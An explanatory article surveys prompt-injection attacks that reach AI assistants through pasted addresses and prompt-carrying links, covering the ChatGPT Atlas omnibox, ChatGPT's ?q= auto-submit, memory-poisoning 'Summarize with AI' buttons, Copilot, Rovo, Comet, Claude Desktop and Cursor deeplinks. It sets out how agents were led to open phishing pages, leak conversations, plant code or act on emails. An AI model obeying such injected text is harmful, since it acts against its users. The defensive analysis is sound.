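The criminals have kept changing which program they send people to. Heise's *Users start malware* reports that a campaign in February 2026 returned to Windows Terminal. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes another that gave intruders a hidden connection into the victim's company network. Terminal handles long scripts more reliably than the Run dialog, which accepts at most 259 characters. The Hacker News' *ClickFix Smuggles Payloads Through Browser Cache to Bypass Windows Run Limits* (2026) reports that other criminals kept using the Run dialog but got around its limits by having the web page store part of the attack in the browser's cache beforehand.

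### Advice, and a paste rule for File Explorer

Microsoft advises people to be aware of what they copy and paste, which is hard when a web page itself has filled the clipboard, as in the "copy link" scenario that researchers later described for Atlas. Check Point gives advice that is easier to apply. It tells people to be very suspicious of any page or email that asks them to paste commands into a system dialog or the File Explorer address bar, because legitimate sites rarely need this.

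Microsoft recommends that companies disable the Run dialog where employees don't need it and restrict PowerShell for ordinary users. Restricting PowerShell probably does more, because the restrictions can apply wherever the command came from, and criminals have already sent people to an input box other than the Run dialog.

Running a command by hand can also bypass checks that depend on where software came from. Microsoft found that a command the user runs in Terminal can avoid some of the checks that macOS normally applies to downloaded apps, even though the attacker's program also came from the internet.

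The browsers' fix would not work unchanged in File Explorer, because commands there have no common prefix to remove. File Explorer could instead let pasted text open folders and files but not start programs with instructions attached. Most people who paste text there are probably pasting a path, so this rule would inconvenience few of them. It would also have to cover dragged text and text edited after pasting. The rule would be impractical in Windows Terminal, where programmers routinely paste commands. Even in File Explorer, a scammer could still dictate a short command for the victim to type.

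## The ChatGPT Atlas address bar, 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025, at first only for Macs. Three days later NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack on the browser's address bar. A stranger's request in plain English could do harm if it sat inside something that looked like a web address.

### How a failed address became a request

Jordà (2025) describes the attack in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*. An attacker writes a string that begins like an address, with `https:` and something resembling a site name, but contains a deliberate error. The rest of the string contains instructions for the agent. A user mistakes the string for a link and pastes it into the address bar. Because it isn't a valid address, Atlas passes all of it to ChatGPT as a prompt. ChatGPT treats the attacker's instructions as the user's own request.

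The fault can be as small as a misplaced space, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*. Atlas sent plain text to ChatGPT by default, whereas other browsers would run a search.

Atlas was right to reject the string, but it should not have treated it as a request from the user. OpenAI's help page *Browsing the Web with ChatGPT Atlas* describes the address bar as being "for URLs and search", which would not have prepared the user for this.

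Tangermann points out in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI’s New AI Browser* that, unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack needs the user to copy and paste the string. This is only a small obstacle for the attacker, because people often paste addresses. Jordà writes that a click could also put the string in the address bar, but doesn't explain how. When someone clicks an ordinary link, the browser parses the link's address directly and doesn't have to guess what kind of text it is.

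### Accepted or rejected?

Some press coverage got the order of events backwards. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* begins by stating that Atlas accepted the disguised prompt "as an url" and therefore subjected it to fewer restrictions than text recognised as a prompt. The article later correctly explains that the string fails inspection and Atlas then treats it as a prompt.

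The two versions call for different fixes. Because Atlas rejected the string as an address and sent it to ChatGPT, the fallback had to change, as NeuralTrust recommended. A stricter address check alone could have made matters worse by sending more strings to ChatGPT. A more forgiving parser that removed the stray space and opened the page might have stopped this particular example, but it would not have helped with strings too badly damaged to repair. If Atlas had accepted the string as an address, it would have tried to open a page and sent the attacker's words to a web server instead of ChatGPT, and the obvious fix would have been a stricter check.

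### One demonstration and two scenarios

NeuralTrust's evidence consists of two screenshots. One shows the string in the address bar, and the other shows the agent with NeuralTrust's own website open, even though the string began by naming a different site. The screenshots are good evidence that the text reached ChatGPT as a prompt and that ChatGPT acted on it at least once.

Jordà doesn't give the version of Atlas, the number of attempts or the share that succeeded. It is also unclear whether agent mode was on. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, users had to switch to that mode from a menu if they wanted ChatGPT to navigate or click, and at launch only Plus, Pro and Business users could do so. If the researchers had switched it on beforehand, people who used Atlas only for chat may not have been at risk. But if ordinary chat could also open a site,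 everyone with Atlas was exposed to at least the simpler version of the attack. Even in chat, ChatGPT could offer to start clicking when a user asked a question, and Atlas sometimes mistook chat messages for agent tasks.

Jordà then describes two ways a criminal might use the flaw. In the first, a web page puts the string behind a "Copy link" button. The user pastes it without looking, and the agent opens a copy of Google's site that asks for a password. NeuralTrust didn't try this, but it would require little beyond the demonstration, in which the agent opened a site the researchers had chosen. The user would still have to type the password. SC Media notes that a person might not see the suspicious text at the end of the string until after submitting it.

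In the second, the string tells the agent to go to Google Drive and delete the user's Excel files. This is much further from what NeuralTrust showed. The agent would need a signed-in Google account and would have to find the files and complete several steps without stopping to ask. Jordà writes only that the agent "may" do this. Opening a web page is a poor test of whether it would, since browser agents do that constantly and have little reason to refuse.

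### What OpenAI's limits would have stopped

OpenAI meant its limits on agent mode for prompt injection in general, but they can be set against the two scenarios.

| Limit on agent mode | Fake Google page | Deleted Drive files |
|---|---|---|
| No running code, downloading files or installing extensions | No help, a password form needs none of these | No help |
| No access to other apps or the computer's own files | No help | No help, the files are on Google's servers |
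| No access to saved passwords or autofill | Stops the agent filling in the password, but not the user | No help if the user is already signed in |
| Pausing on sensitive sites unless the user is watching | Doubtful, a new fake site may not count as sensitive | Only if OpenAI counted Drive as sensitive |
| Training to ask before many important actions | Doubtful, opening a page is a minor action | Probably, if the model did ask |
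| Logged-out mode | No help, the user types the password | Yes, unless the user approves a login |

The first two limits protect the user's computer, but both scenarios take place on websites. The best protection against deletion was that the agent tended to ask for confirmation. A person who had only pasted a link would surely be startled by a request to confirm deleting their spreadsheets. But OpenAI promised only that it had trained ChatGPT to ask before "many" important actions, and training makes a behaviour likely, not certain.

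Another of OpenAI's design choices could have made an attack harder to trace. Atlas did not add the pages that ChatGPT visited in agent mode to the user's browsing history, so a user who later found files missing could not have used the history to see which pages ChatGPT had visited.

The pause on sensitive sites, which OpenAI called Watch Mode, was also hard to observe. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tried to trigger it on GitHub and an online banking site, but Atlas kept navigating both while he was in another application. This was a quick test of two sites a day after launch, though a bank is the kind of site OpenAI had said the feature was for.

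### The claim of fewer safety checks

The most serious claim in NeuralTrust's report is that Atlas applied "fewer safety checks" to the string because it seemed to come from the user. Jordà states this as fact when describing the attack, but later says only that such prompts "may receive fewer checks" than text from web pages. Jordà gives no measurement for either version. SecurityWeek and Tangermann both repeated the stronger one.

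OpenAI had trained its agent to ignore malicious instructions in material such as web pages and emails. It could hardly train the agent to ignore the user, because the agent exists to follow the user's requests. An instruction that appears to come from the user can therefore avoid that defence.

As OpenAI described them, the limits in the table depended on the site the agent was visiting or the action it was about to take, not on who made the request. NeuralTrust offered no evidence that a prompt from the address bar switched any of them off. It could have tested this by placing the same request in the address bar and on a web page, then counting how often the agent obeyed each and how often it stopped to ask. Without such a count, nobody can say whether the disguised address worked better than an ordinary hidden instruction or only as well.

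### Published on the day of discovery

According to Jordà's timeline, NeuralTrust identified and confirmed the flaw on 24 October 2025 and published the details, including a sample string, the same day. The timeline includes no notice to OpenAI. By contrast, joernchen published the Claude Code flaw only after Anthropic had released a fixed version.

Immediate publication is defensible when a trick is so simple that others will soon find it, and this one needed no special tools. But it left OpenAI no time to fix the flaw before everyone could read how the attack worked. It also left the report without a response from OpenAI, which might have settled whether the attack needed agent mode.

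OpenAI did not answer when The Register, a technology news site, asked about the finding, according to Tangermann, though it may have replied to others. The day before NeuralTrust's report came out, Fortune (2025) asked about other attacks on Atlas, and OpenAI referred it to a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. The statement, dated 22 October, predates NeuralTrust's report, but it is the fullest account of OpenAI's position at the time.

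Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend a lot of time and money on it. OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and had built overlapping safeguards and systems for detecting attacks. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for tasks that didn't need the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode was best for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart.

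Willison, who quotes most of the statement, welcomed its candour and liked the plan to detect and block new attacks quickly. OpenAI can watch for attacks across all its users, so a successful trick should stop working soon. He was less happy with the advice about modes, which he thought left users to make security decisions that few are equipped for. The address-bar attack strengthens this objection, because Stuckey's advice assumes that people know when they are giving the agent a task, and someone who pastes a link doesn't think they are doing so.

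### No repair in the release notes

OpenAI mentioned no fix for malformed addresses in the Atlas release notes it published from the browser's launch until 10 March 2026. The notes do include very small changes to the address bar, such as support for numbers with commas in calculations, added in January 2026. However, the notes for several versions consist only of "Bug fixes", including one from 13 November 2025, less than three weeks after NeuralTrust's report. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw without saying so, as Anthropic apparently did at first with the Claude Code link.

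On 28 October, OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's. Fortune had just reported that somebody had attacked Atlas by hiding "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. After the change, an agent that pressed such a button could no longer leave a malicious link for the user to paste later. The change probably doesn't affect NeuralTrust's scenario, in which the user presses the "Copy link" button and the string goes to the user's own clipboard.

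Other changes may have accidentally fixed part of the problem. After Atlas let users make Google their default search engine and began choosing between ChatGPT and Google itself, some malformed addresses may have gone to an ordinary search. The word-count rule that Pike observed in December might have had the same effect, because a string of run-together words could count as very short. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of NeuralTrust's test on a later version, so it isn't known whether the attack still worked when Atlas closed.

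### Training the agent against hidden instructions

Two months after the report, OpenAI described its main defensive work on Atlas in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI trained a language model to attack the company's browser agent. The attacking model drafts a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve the draft, and repeats this process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting the agent to carry out the malicious task.

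Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find attacks before they did. OpenAI's own attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to send a resignation letter. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows it, and resigns on the user's behalf.

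OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks it had found, and released it to all Atlas users. The company did not report how often the attacks succeeded before and after the training. It also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

The post covers instructions hidden in content that the agent processes, such as emails, calendar invitations and web pages, but doesn't mention the address bar. The training teaches the agent to ignore such instructions and stick to what the user wanted. In the resignation example, the agent can compare the email's instruction with the user's request for an out-of-office reply. A user who pastes a disguised address has made no other request, so the only instruction in the conversation is the attacker's, and the software has presented it as the user's.

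A well-trained model might still detect that the supposed request starts with a broken web address and prompt the user to clarify it. OpenAI hasn't reported testing for this. In the same post, OpenAI recommends giving the agent specific instructions instead of broad ones, but this only helps users who know they are instructing an agent. Its advice to read confirmation requests carefully is more useful here, since a confirmation request may be the user's first sign that the agent is acting.

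### The end of Atlas and its successors

OpenAI announced the closure of Atlas on 9 July 2026, a month before the browser's last day. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI's cutting of side projects to compete with Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the address bar played a part. OpenAI did warn that a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates, and gave this as a reason to leave promptly.

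OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents the replacements as building on what the company learned from Atlas. ChatGPT can now use the web in three ways: through a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer, and an extension for Chrome.

The desktop app's browser is the closest to Atlas. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* confirms that it has an address bar, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* reports that the app can suggest addresses as the user types. But OpenAI's help pages do not explain whether the browser responds to a failed address by searching, showing an error or passing the text to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) does not explain this in any entry from mid-June to 10 September either, and no researcher appears to have published a test.

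A wrong guess could now do more harm in some ways and less in others. The new agent can download files, which Atlas's agent could not do. But according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT now asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a looser setting. In NeuralTrust's demonstration, ChatGPT would have asked the user before the agent reached the researchers' site. This check would protect files on Google Drive less if the user had already allowed Drive. The built-in browser also keeps its cookies and logins separate from Chrome's, so at first the agent can reach fewer accounts than it could in a browser the user used for everything.

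As OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes it, the cloud browser avoids the problem of a shared address bar because users type their tasks into a chat, where they expect ChatGPT to act on them. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before visiting a new site, and it asks again before actions that are hard to reverse, even on a site the user has approved. Before ChatGPT presents a sign-in form, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. This kind of check could catch a fake Google page.

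People who use the Chrome extension still have Chrome's own address bar, which falls back to search, and ChatGPT sits in a separate panel. If a user pastes the string into that panel and asks ChatGPT to open the link, the attacker's words again become part of the user's message. ChatGPT turns pasted text over 10,000 characters into an attachment, but a disguised address is far too short to trigger this, and OpenAI introduced the feature to keep the input box tidy and save room in the conversation.

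## Links that carry prompts into AI assistants

Many AI assistants accept a prompt inside a valid web address, so someone who clicks an ordinary link may send the assistant a message that a stranger wrote. The browser correctly recognises the address, opens the right site and shows the right name in the address bar. The risk arises afterwards, from how the assistant's page handles the text in the link.

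### How a link fills the input field

The prompt is stored in the link's query string. For example, when a browser opens the hypothetical link `https://assistant.example/?q=soup%20recipes`, the page's code finds the value named `q`, decodes it and puts "soup recipes" in the input field. Search engines use the same method, often also with the letter `q`.

In *GPT and Claude from your URL bar*, Hunner (2024) used such links to start chats from the browser's address bar. Browsers let people add their own search engines by entering an address with `%s` in place of the search words. Hunner found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could be added this way. Google's Gemini did not seem to support this at the time. Once an assistant is added, the user types a short prefix, a space and a question, and the browser builds the link and opens it.

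Other people can write the links too. In *URL query param to open chat with initial message*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user gave an example of a link containing a prompt for ChatGPT to summarise an article in five bullet points. ChatGPT began to answer as soon as the page loaded. Anthropic suggests putting links to Claude Code in the written procedures that engineers follow during an outage, so one click opens the affected project with a diagnostic question in the box. A failed software test could also produce a link that names the failing job.

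The address looks the same whoever wrote it, so the assistant's page can't determine from the address alone whether a question came from Hunner or a stranger.

### Prefill and auto-submit

An assistant that only prefills puts the link's text in the input field, where the user can read, change, delete or send it. An assistant that auto-submits also sends the text, so the user can prevent this only by not clicking the link.

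Search engines have long run the query in a link as soon as the user opens it, with little objection. Submitting a prompt this way becomes dangerous when an AI assistant can read the user's email, fetch web pages or save facts for later conversations, because a stranger's prompt can then trigger any of these actions.

Prefill requires one extra key press from the user. This is a small annoyance many times a day for someone who uses an assistant as a search engine and has already typed the question and pressed Enter once. But for someone who clicked a link on an unfamiliar page, the pause is the only chance to find out what the link contains. An assistant that treats all links alike must either annoy the first user or deny the second that chance.

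### ChatGPT's first repair and its second

ChatGPT automatically submitted prompts contained in a link's ?q= parameter. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from the security company Tenable, rates this as a high-severity flaw. A link could change how ChatGPT behaved as soon as the page loaded, and could ask it to save the change in its memory. It could also tell ChatGPT to summarise a malicious website, which would then supply further instructions. Whoever wrote the link could also use other parameters to choose the model and turn on web search.

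Tenable reported the flaw to OpenAI on 15 April 2025 and wrote again six days later. OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users on 22 April and told Tenable on 30 April that everyone had it. On 6 May, Tenable found that the flaw remained. OpenAI asked for ideas, which Tenable sent, and was still working on the problem on 7 June. Tenable then announced that it would publish on 14 July. On 11 July, 87 days after the first report, OpenAI replied that it had added protections against auto-submission.

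Neither company has explained why the first repair failed. The second repair used the Sec-Fetch-Site header, a line of information that the browser sends with its request for a page. It indicates where the request came from in relation to the site that receives it.

| How the person reached the assistant's page | Value of the header |
|---|---|
| Typed the address or opened a bookmark | `none` |
| Followed a link from a page with the same origin | `same-origin` |
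| Followed a link from elsewhere on the same site, such as a help page with its own host name | `same-site` |
| Followed a link from any other website | `cross-site` |

The browser fills in the value, and code on a web page can't change it, so a malicious site can't make it look as if the user typed the link.

Tenable doesn't give OpenAI's exact rule. An obvious one would be to auto-submit when the value is `none` and only prefill when it is `cross-site`. Hunner's searches would then work as before, while a prompt from a link on a stranger's page would not be sent until the user submitted it. This rule would use information that the browser has but the address doesn't contain, without examining the prompt. Chrome similarly uses the fact that a user has pasted something.

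However, the header describes how the visit began, not who wrote the text. If someone copies a link from a web page and pastes it into the address bar, the browser normally treats it as if the user had typed it. Links opened from a separate mail or chat program are also a problem, because no website sent the person to the assistant.

OpenAI seems to have gone further than the obvious rule. In *It's Dead Jim?*, another thread on its forum, a user who had made ChatGPT the browser's default search engine complained that searches now stopped at a filled-in prompt box. The user's search address named a GPT-5 model, so the complaint must postdate Tenable's advisory. According to *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026), by January 2026 ChatGPT deliberately left such prompts unsent for security reasons. eeriemyxi had written a small add-on that submitted them anyway. If the fix annoys users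 enough, some may undo it by installing an add-on that submits prompts from every link, including links from strangers.

### Buttons that ask to be remembered

Tenable's links were demonstrations, but in February 2026 Microsoft published evidence that companies were using the same method on real people, mostly for advertising. Some websites had added "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened an AI assistant with a prompt to write a summary and also to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

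The second request exploits memory, a feature that lets an assistant keep facts about the user between conversations, normally details such as a preference for formal replies. If the assistant saves a company's claim about itself as one of these facts, the claim could affect recommendations weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples were instructions to treat the company as an authority or a source to cite. The most aggressive prompts put a whole advertisement, including a list of product features, into the assistant's memory.

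Many of these companies probably didn't think of the buttons as an attack. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for the buttons. The tools' makers advertised them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is the work of getting a site to appear higher in search results). A website owner could add a button by installing a plugin.

The study counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the claim, or whether any later answer changed. Microsoft acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own Copilot. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is invented.

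Microsoft also says the prompts run automatically after the click, but that can't have been true for every assistant. Its list of link formats includes Claude's web page, which only fills in the prompt, and by then ChatGPT apparently did the same. With those assistants, visitors had to send the prompt themselves, including its request to remember the company. Many may well have sent it without reading to the end, since they wanted the summary.

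The figure of 50 is also hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't give the total number of assistant links in the traffic, so the share that contained such requests is unknown. The count excluded links that people encountered only on websites, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. Microsoft was looking for attempts to influence memory, so its finding that every prompt contained a phrase like "remember" or "in future conversations" is less informative.

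Microsoft recommends that companies look for these links in their email by searching for assistant addresses whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This should catch links made with the ready-made tools, but it would also catch an innocent link that asks an assistant to cite its sources, and it would miss requests that use other words. Microsoft advises individuals to hover over links before clicking them and to check their assistant's saved memories occasionally. Checking the memories is more useful because it works even if the user has already clicked a link and can't remember where.

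### The same first step in Comet, Copilot and Rovo

Security researchers repeatedly found assistants that treated a link's text as the user's own request. They named each discovery and combined it with other flaws to extract private data. Each of these attacks began with a prompt in a link, though the later steps differed.

| Name | Assistant | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometJacking | Perplexity's Comet browser | 27 August 2025 | By 7 October 2025 |
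| Reprompt | Microsoft's Copilot Personal | August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | No date published | By 4 June 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian's Rovo | No date published | By August 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft's Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

The security company LayerX found that Perplexity's Comet browser treated parts of a link's query string as instructions to its agent. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A spokesperson later told Perrigo (2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*) that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had since found and fixed the problem on its own. Outsiders can't tell who was at fault in the correspondence, but the fix shows that LayerX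 had found a real flaw.

The other four discoveries came from Varonis, a data-security company. *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link to Copilot Personal, the version for private users, that had the same effect as typing the prompt it contained and pressing Enter. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so checking the domain name would not have helped. Windows Central (2026), citing Varonis, reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and had fixed it by 13 January 2026.

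Microsoft may have changed the links in stages. In November, Jeloudev (2025), in *Copilot Web App*, reported as a bug that Copilot no longer put a link's text in the chat box. It showed the text at the top of the page instead, so the user needed an extra click to start a conversation. This stopped Copilot from working as a browser's search engine. Microsoft already had Varonis's report by then, so the change could have been deliberate, though nothing confirms it.

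Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. But Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described the same first step in that version's search page, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The page was designed to accept a search query in the link, but the language model that processed the query also carried out any instructions it contained. Labeling an input field "search" therefore does not ensure that its contents will be treated only as a query if a language model processes them.

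Microsoft's own entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on 4 June. It rates the flaw critical and classes it as command injection, the same family as the shell flaws. Microsoft had already repaired its servers, so customers had nothing to install. The entry doesn't state which part of the attack the repair stopped. SearchLeak needed three separate weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped the attack, but if a company fixes only a later step, the next researcher can start from the same link.

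Ordinary Copilot links only filled in the prompt box, but Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows that adding an undocumented second value to the link made the page also send the prompt, without the user's review. Varonis' researchers found the value by repeatedly asking Copilot why prompts could not run automatically. Copilot named it and said that Microsoft had disabled it, but it worked when the researchers tried it. Programmers often leave such switches in place after they stop using them. Microsoft took about eight months to fix the flaw.

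Atlassian's Rovo answers questions from a company's project plans, documents and connected services. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could start a Rovo chat with no warning, no confirmation and no label showing that the prompt had come from outside. Atlassian has fixed the flaw. A label would have been easy to add because Rovo received the prompt in a value reserved for prompts from links, so the software already had the information about where it came from.

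None of these five flaws is known to have harmed anyone. Perplexity denied that anybody had exploited CometJacking, Microsoft's entry records no exploitation of SearchLeak, and Varonis saw no sign that CoSnitch had been exploited. Varonis and LayerX sell protection against such attacks, but their findings agree. The makers also changed their products in response, so the first step these attacks share is hard to dispute.

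Varonis advises software makers to treat text from links as untrusted at every step, including when the assistant repeats or continues a task. A check at the start would not be enough, because Copilot's safeguard against leaking data had covered only the first request in a series.

### Claude on the web, on the desktop and in the terminal

When a link carried a prompt to Claude's web page, the prompt appeared in the input field and the user had to press Enter to send it. Claude Desktop, the app for Mac and Windows, opened links that began with `claude://` and sent the prompt immediately. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* demonstrated this with a link containing a request for a joke. Both versions used the same name for the prompt parameter, so someone who knew only the web page would have expected a chance to review the prompt before it was sent.

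The desktop app submitted the prompt automatically, without the user's consent, and then showed it in the conversation. But it folded long messages, so the user saw only the first few lines and had to click for the rest. If those lines made a harmless request, the user had little reason to look further.

Oasis found that such a prompt could get Claude to copy earlier conversations to an attacker's account, even if the user had connected no other tools. If the user had installed Anthropic's extension for working with local files, the prompt could also get Claude to add an extra piece of code to a program the user later asked for. Claude could ask permission before changing a file, but Oasis got around this with an instruction that took effect only when the user asked for a program. The user then had no reason to refuse, because the permission request concerned a file they wanted.

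Anthropic's fix, in version 1.1.2321, made the desktop app behave like the web page. It also closed a gap that let an advertisement show a genuine `claude.com` address and lead to one of these links. Another researcher had independently reported the auto-submission.

According to Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link*, the app now prefills a link's prompt for the user to review. A link can also suggest a folder for Claude to work in, which the app asks the user to confirm every time, even if they have trusted it before. This avoids a weakness behind the Claude Code settings flaw, where an earlier decision to trust a project also covered a stranger's link to it.

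Claude Code also requires the user to press Enter, and it is the most explicit about where the prompt came from. A line below the input box reads "Prompt from an external link" until the user sends or clears the text. For prompts of more than 1,000 characters, the line also gives the length and includes an instruction to scroll through the whole prompt. This label, which Rovo lacked, helps most when someone has clicked a link without realising that it contained a prompt, or has returned to the window after a break and can't remember typing anything.

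Review still depends on users being able to see the text and willing to read it. Before studying the desktop app, Oasis found a way to hide part of a prefilled prompt on Claude's web page, so a user who pressed Enter, as the rule requires, also sent words they couldn't see. Length is a more ordinary obstacle. A link to Claude Desktop can hold roughly 14,000 characters, well over 2,000 words of English. Few people would read that much before sending it, particularly if the first paragraph was what they expected.

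Anthropic suggests that people who write long links for their colleagues save the prompt in the project as a skill, a stored set of instructions, so that the link only has to name it. A short link is easy to check, and the instructions go through the same review as the rest of the project's files. Strangers can still put any text they like in their own links.

Some platforms block such links. GitHub shows only the label of a `claude-cli://` link in a project's documentation, so nobody can click it. Companies can also stop Claude Code from registering as the program that opens these links. Both measures block useful links as well as harmful ones.

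### When the confirmation leaves out the command

Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, asked for confirmation before it acted on a link, but did not show users enough information to decide. Its links could install a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that gives an AI agent extra tools. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to such programs. The link supplied the command Cursor needed to start the server.

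When a user clicked such a link, Cursor opened a dialog that showed the command but not its arguments. NIST's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail* explains that a user could examine and approve the dialog and so run the full command, including the hidden arguments. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

The arguments often matter more than the program's name. Many developers run `python` every day, but what it does depends on the code specified in its arguments. The same is true of `ssh`, and the Git flaw of 2017 depended on it. A user who saw only the name in Cursor's dialog could recognise a reputable program and still not know what it would do. Advice to read before clicking would not have helped, because the arguments were not on the screen.

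Cursor's developers had considered this danger when a user proposed, in *New Deep Link to Trigger Agent Requests*, links that would put a prompt in Cursor's input box. They replied that Cursor allowed prompt links only from its own services, because a stranger could use one to request something harmful and it was "hard to confirm what a deeplink would do before it is run". This caution was sensible, but Cursor already had the installation links, which could start a program without involving the model, so the developers were stricter about prompts than about commands. They later changed their minds, and by July 2026 Cursor accepted prompt links.

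Repairing the dialog did not end the problem. OSV (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that in versions up to 1.7.28 a specially written link could bypass Cursor's standard warning and hide the command again. In July 2026, Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) reported that the dialog now included the arguments, but in a box one line high, so part of a long command lay out of view. Cursor told Adversa AI that it had known about the cause since 27 April, but version 3.9.8, the latest on the day of publication, still had the flaw.

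The first repair added the arguments to the dialog but did not ensure that people could see them. Adversa AI proposes wrapping the text over several lines, or showing its length with a button to display all of it. Claude Code's notice about long prompts does something similar. Either small change would let users see the full command, though they would still have to understand it.

Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, says that an attacker still needs a click and an approval, and that a link adds only modestly to what a criminal could already do with a fake website. Its concern is what a developer's computer contains, such as passwords for other systems and access to software that many people use. It advises companies to let employees install only servers from an approved list, so that whether a stranger's program runs doesn't depend on how one person reads a dialog.

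## How an agent should settle what an input is

The published cases differ in who misread the string and in whether a fallback played any part.

| Case | Who misread the string | Fallback | What the wrong reading could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film title in Dia | Dia, which took a title for a question | None | Open an unwanted chat | None published |
| All-Cyrillic copy of `apple.com` | The person | None, the address was valid | Lead the person to a fake site | Chrome, and later Firefox, show the encoded name |
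| Git address of 2017 | ssh, which took a host for an option | None | Run a program on the user's computer | Git rejects hosts that begin with a dash |
| Claude Code settings link | An early parser, which took a prompt for settings | None | Run commands before the user could read the prompt | The parser distinguishes options from their values |
| Pasted `javascript:` code | The person, who didn't know it was code | None | Act as the user on the open site | Browsers remove the prefix from pasted text |
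| FileFix | The person, who took a command for a file path | None, starting programs is a normal function | Install malicious software | Advice and company restrictions |
| Disguised address in Atlas | The person, who took a request for an address | Atlas sent the failed address to ChatGPT | Send the agent to a stranger's site, and perhaps more | None announced |
| ChatGPT prompt links | ChatGPT's page, which took a stranger's text for the user's | None | Change what ChatGPT remembered | Protection against auto-submission |
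| Cursor installation link | The person, who saw only part of the command | None | Run a stranger's program | The dialog includes the arguments, though long ones can run out of view |

Only Atlas tried a second reading after the first failed. The other software accepted the string on its first reading, so a rule about failed addresses would have changed nothing there. Most of the six recommendations Jordà made for AI browsers after the Atlas finding concern other matters, such as which mode the field is in and what the agent may do with the text. The repairs to links and dialogs suggest two more rules, which are to prefill text without submitting it and to show the full action when asking for confirmation.

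### Strict parsing without a silent fallback

Jordà recommends that browsers parse addresses strictly by the standard. If any ambiguity remains, the browser should neither open the string nor pass it to the assistant. Before deciding, it should normalize spacing, capitalization and look-alike characters so that disguised input can't affect the result. It should also block input that combines the start of an address with commands.

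The ban on passing failed addresses to the assistant would inconvenience users very little, since someone who mistypes an address wasn't trying to start an agent. Refusing at "any ambiguity" would inconvenience them more, because the standard parser repairs addresses like `https:example.org`, and people benefit from such repairs every day. The ban on mixed input would inconvenience them most, because "summarise https://example.org/report" is among the most natural things to type into an AI browser. A browser could allow some combinations, but its makers would then be writing another list of guesses about what people mean.

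Evening out the characters is safe only if the browser then uses the same string that it checked, as Subversion does with host names.

The best objection to refusal is that it inconveniences people who make a common typing mistake in order to stop a rare attack. Chromium avoids this by running a search instead. This suggests a narrower rule: a browser may fall back only to an interpretation that can do less than the one it tried first. Search meets this rule, except that it reduces privacy by sending the text to a search company. Atlas broke the rule by falling back from opening a page to instructing an agent.

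### One field that guesses, or visible modes

Pike argues that people ideally wouldn't think about modes and would just type enough to make their intent clear, then press Enter, and expects search and chat services to converge until one field gives nearly everyone a good result. Jordà wants users to choose between "Navigate" and "Ask", with the current choice clearly visible and no silent switching.

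Pike's examples of what a wrong guess can cause are unwanted chats about films and recipes, while Jordà's are a stolen password and deleted files. SecurityWeek drew the same contrast between the products, writing that Chrome's field takes addresses and search terms, whereas the one in Atlas took addresses and "prompts to obey". Pike also hopes for software that acts "without any unpleasant surprises", which is difficult to promise once pressing Enter can start an agent.

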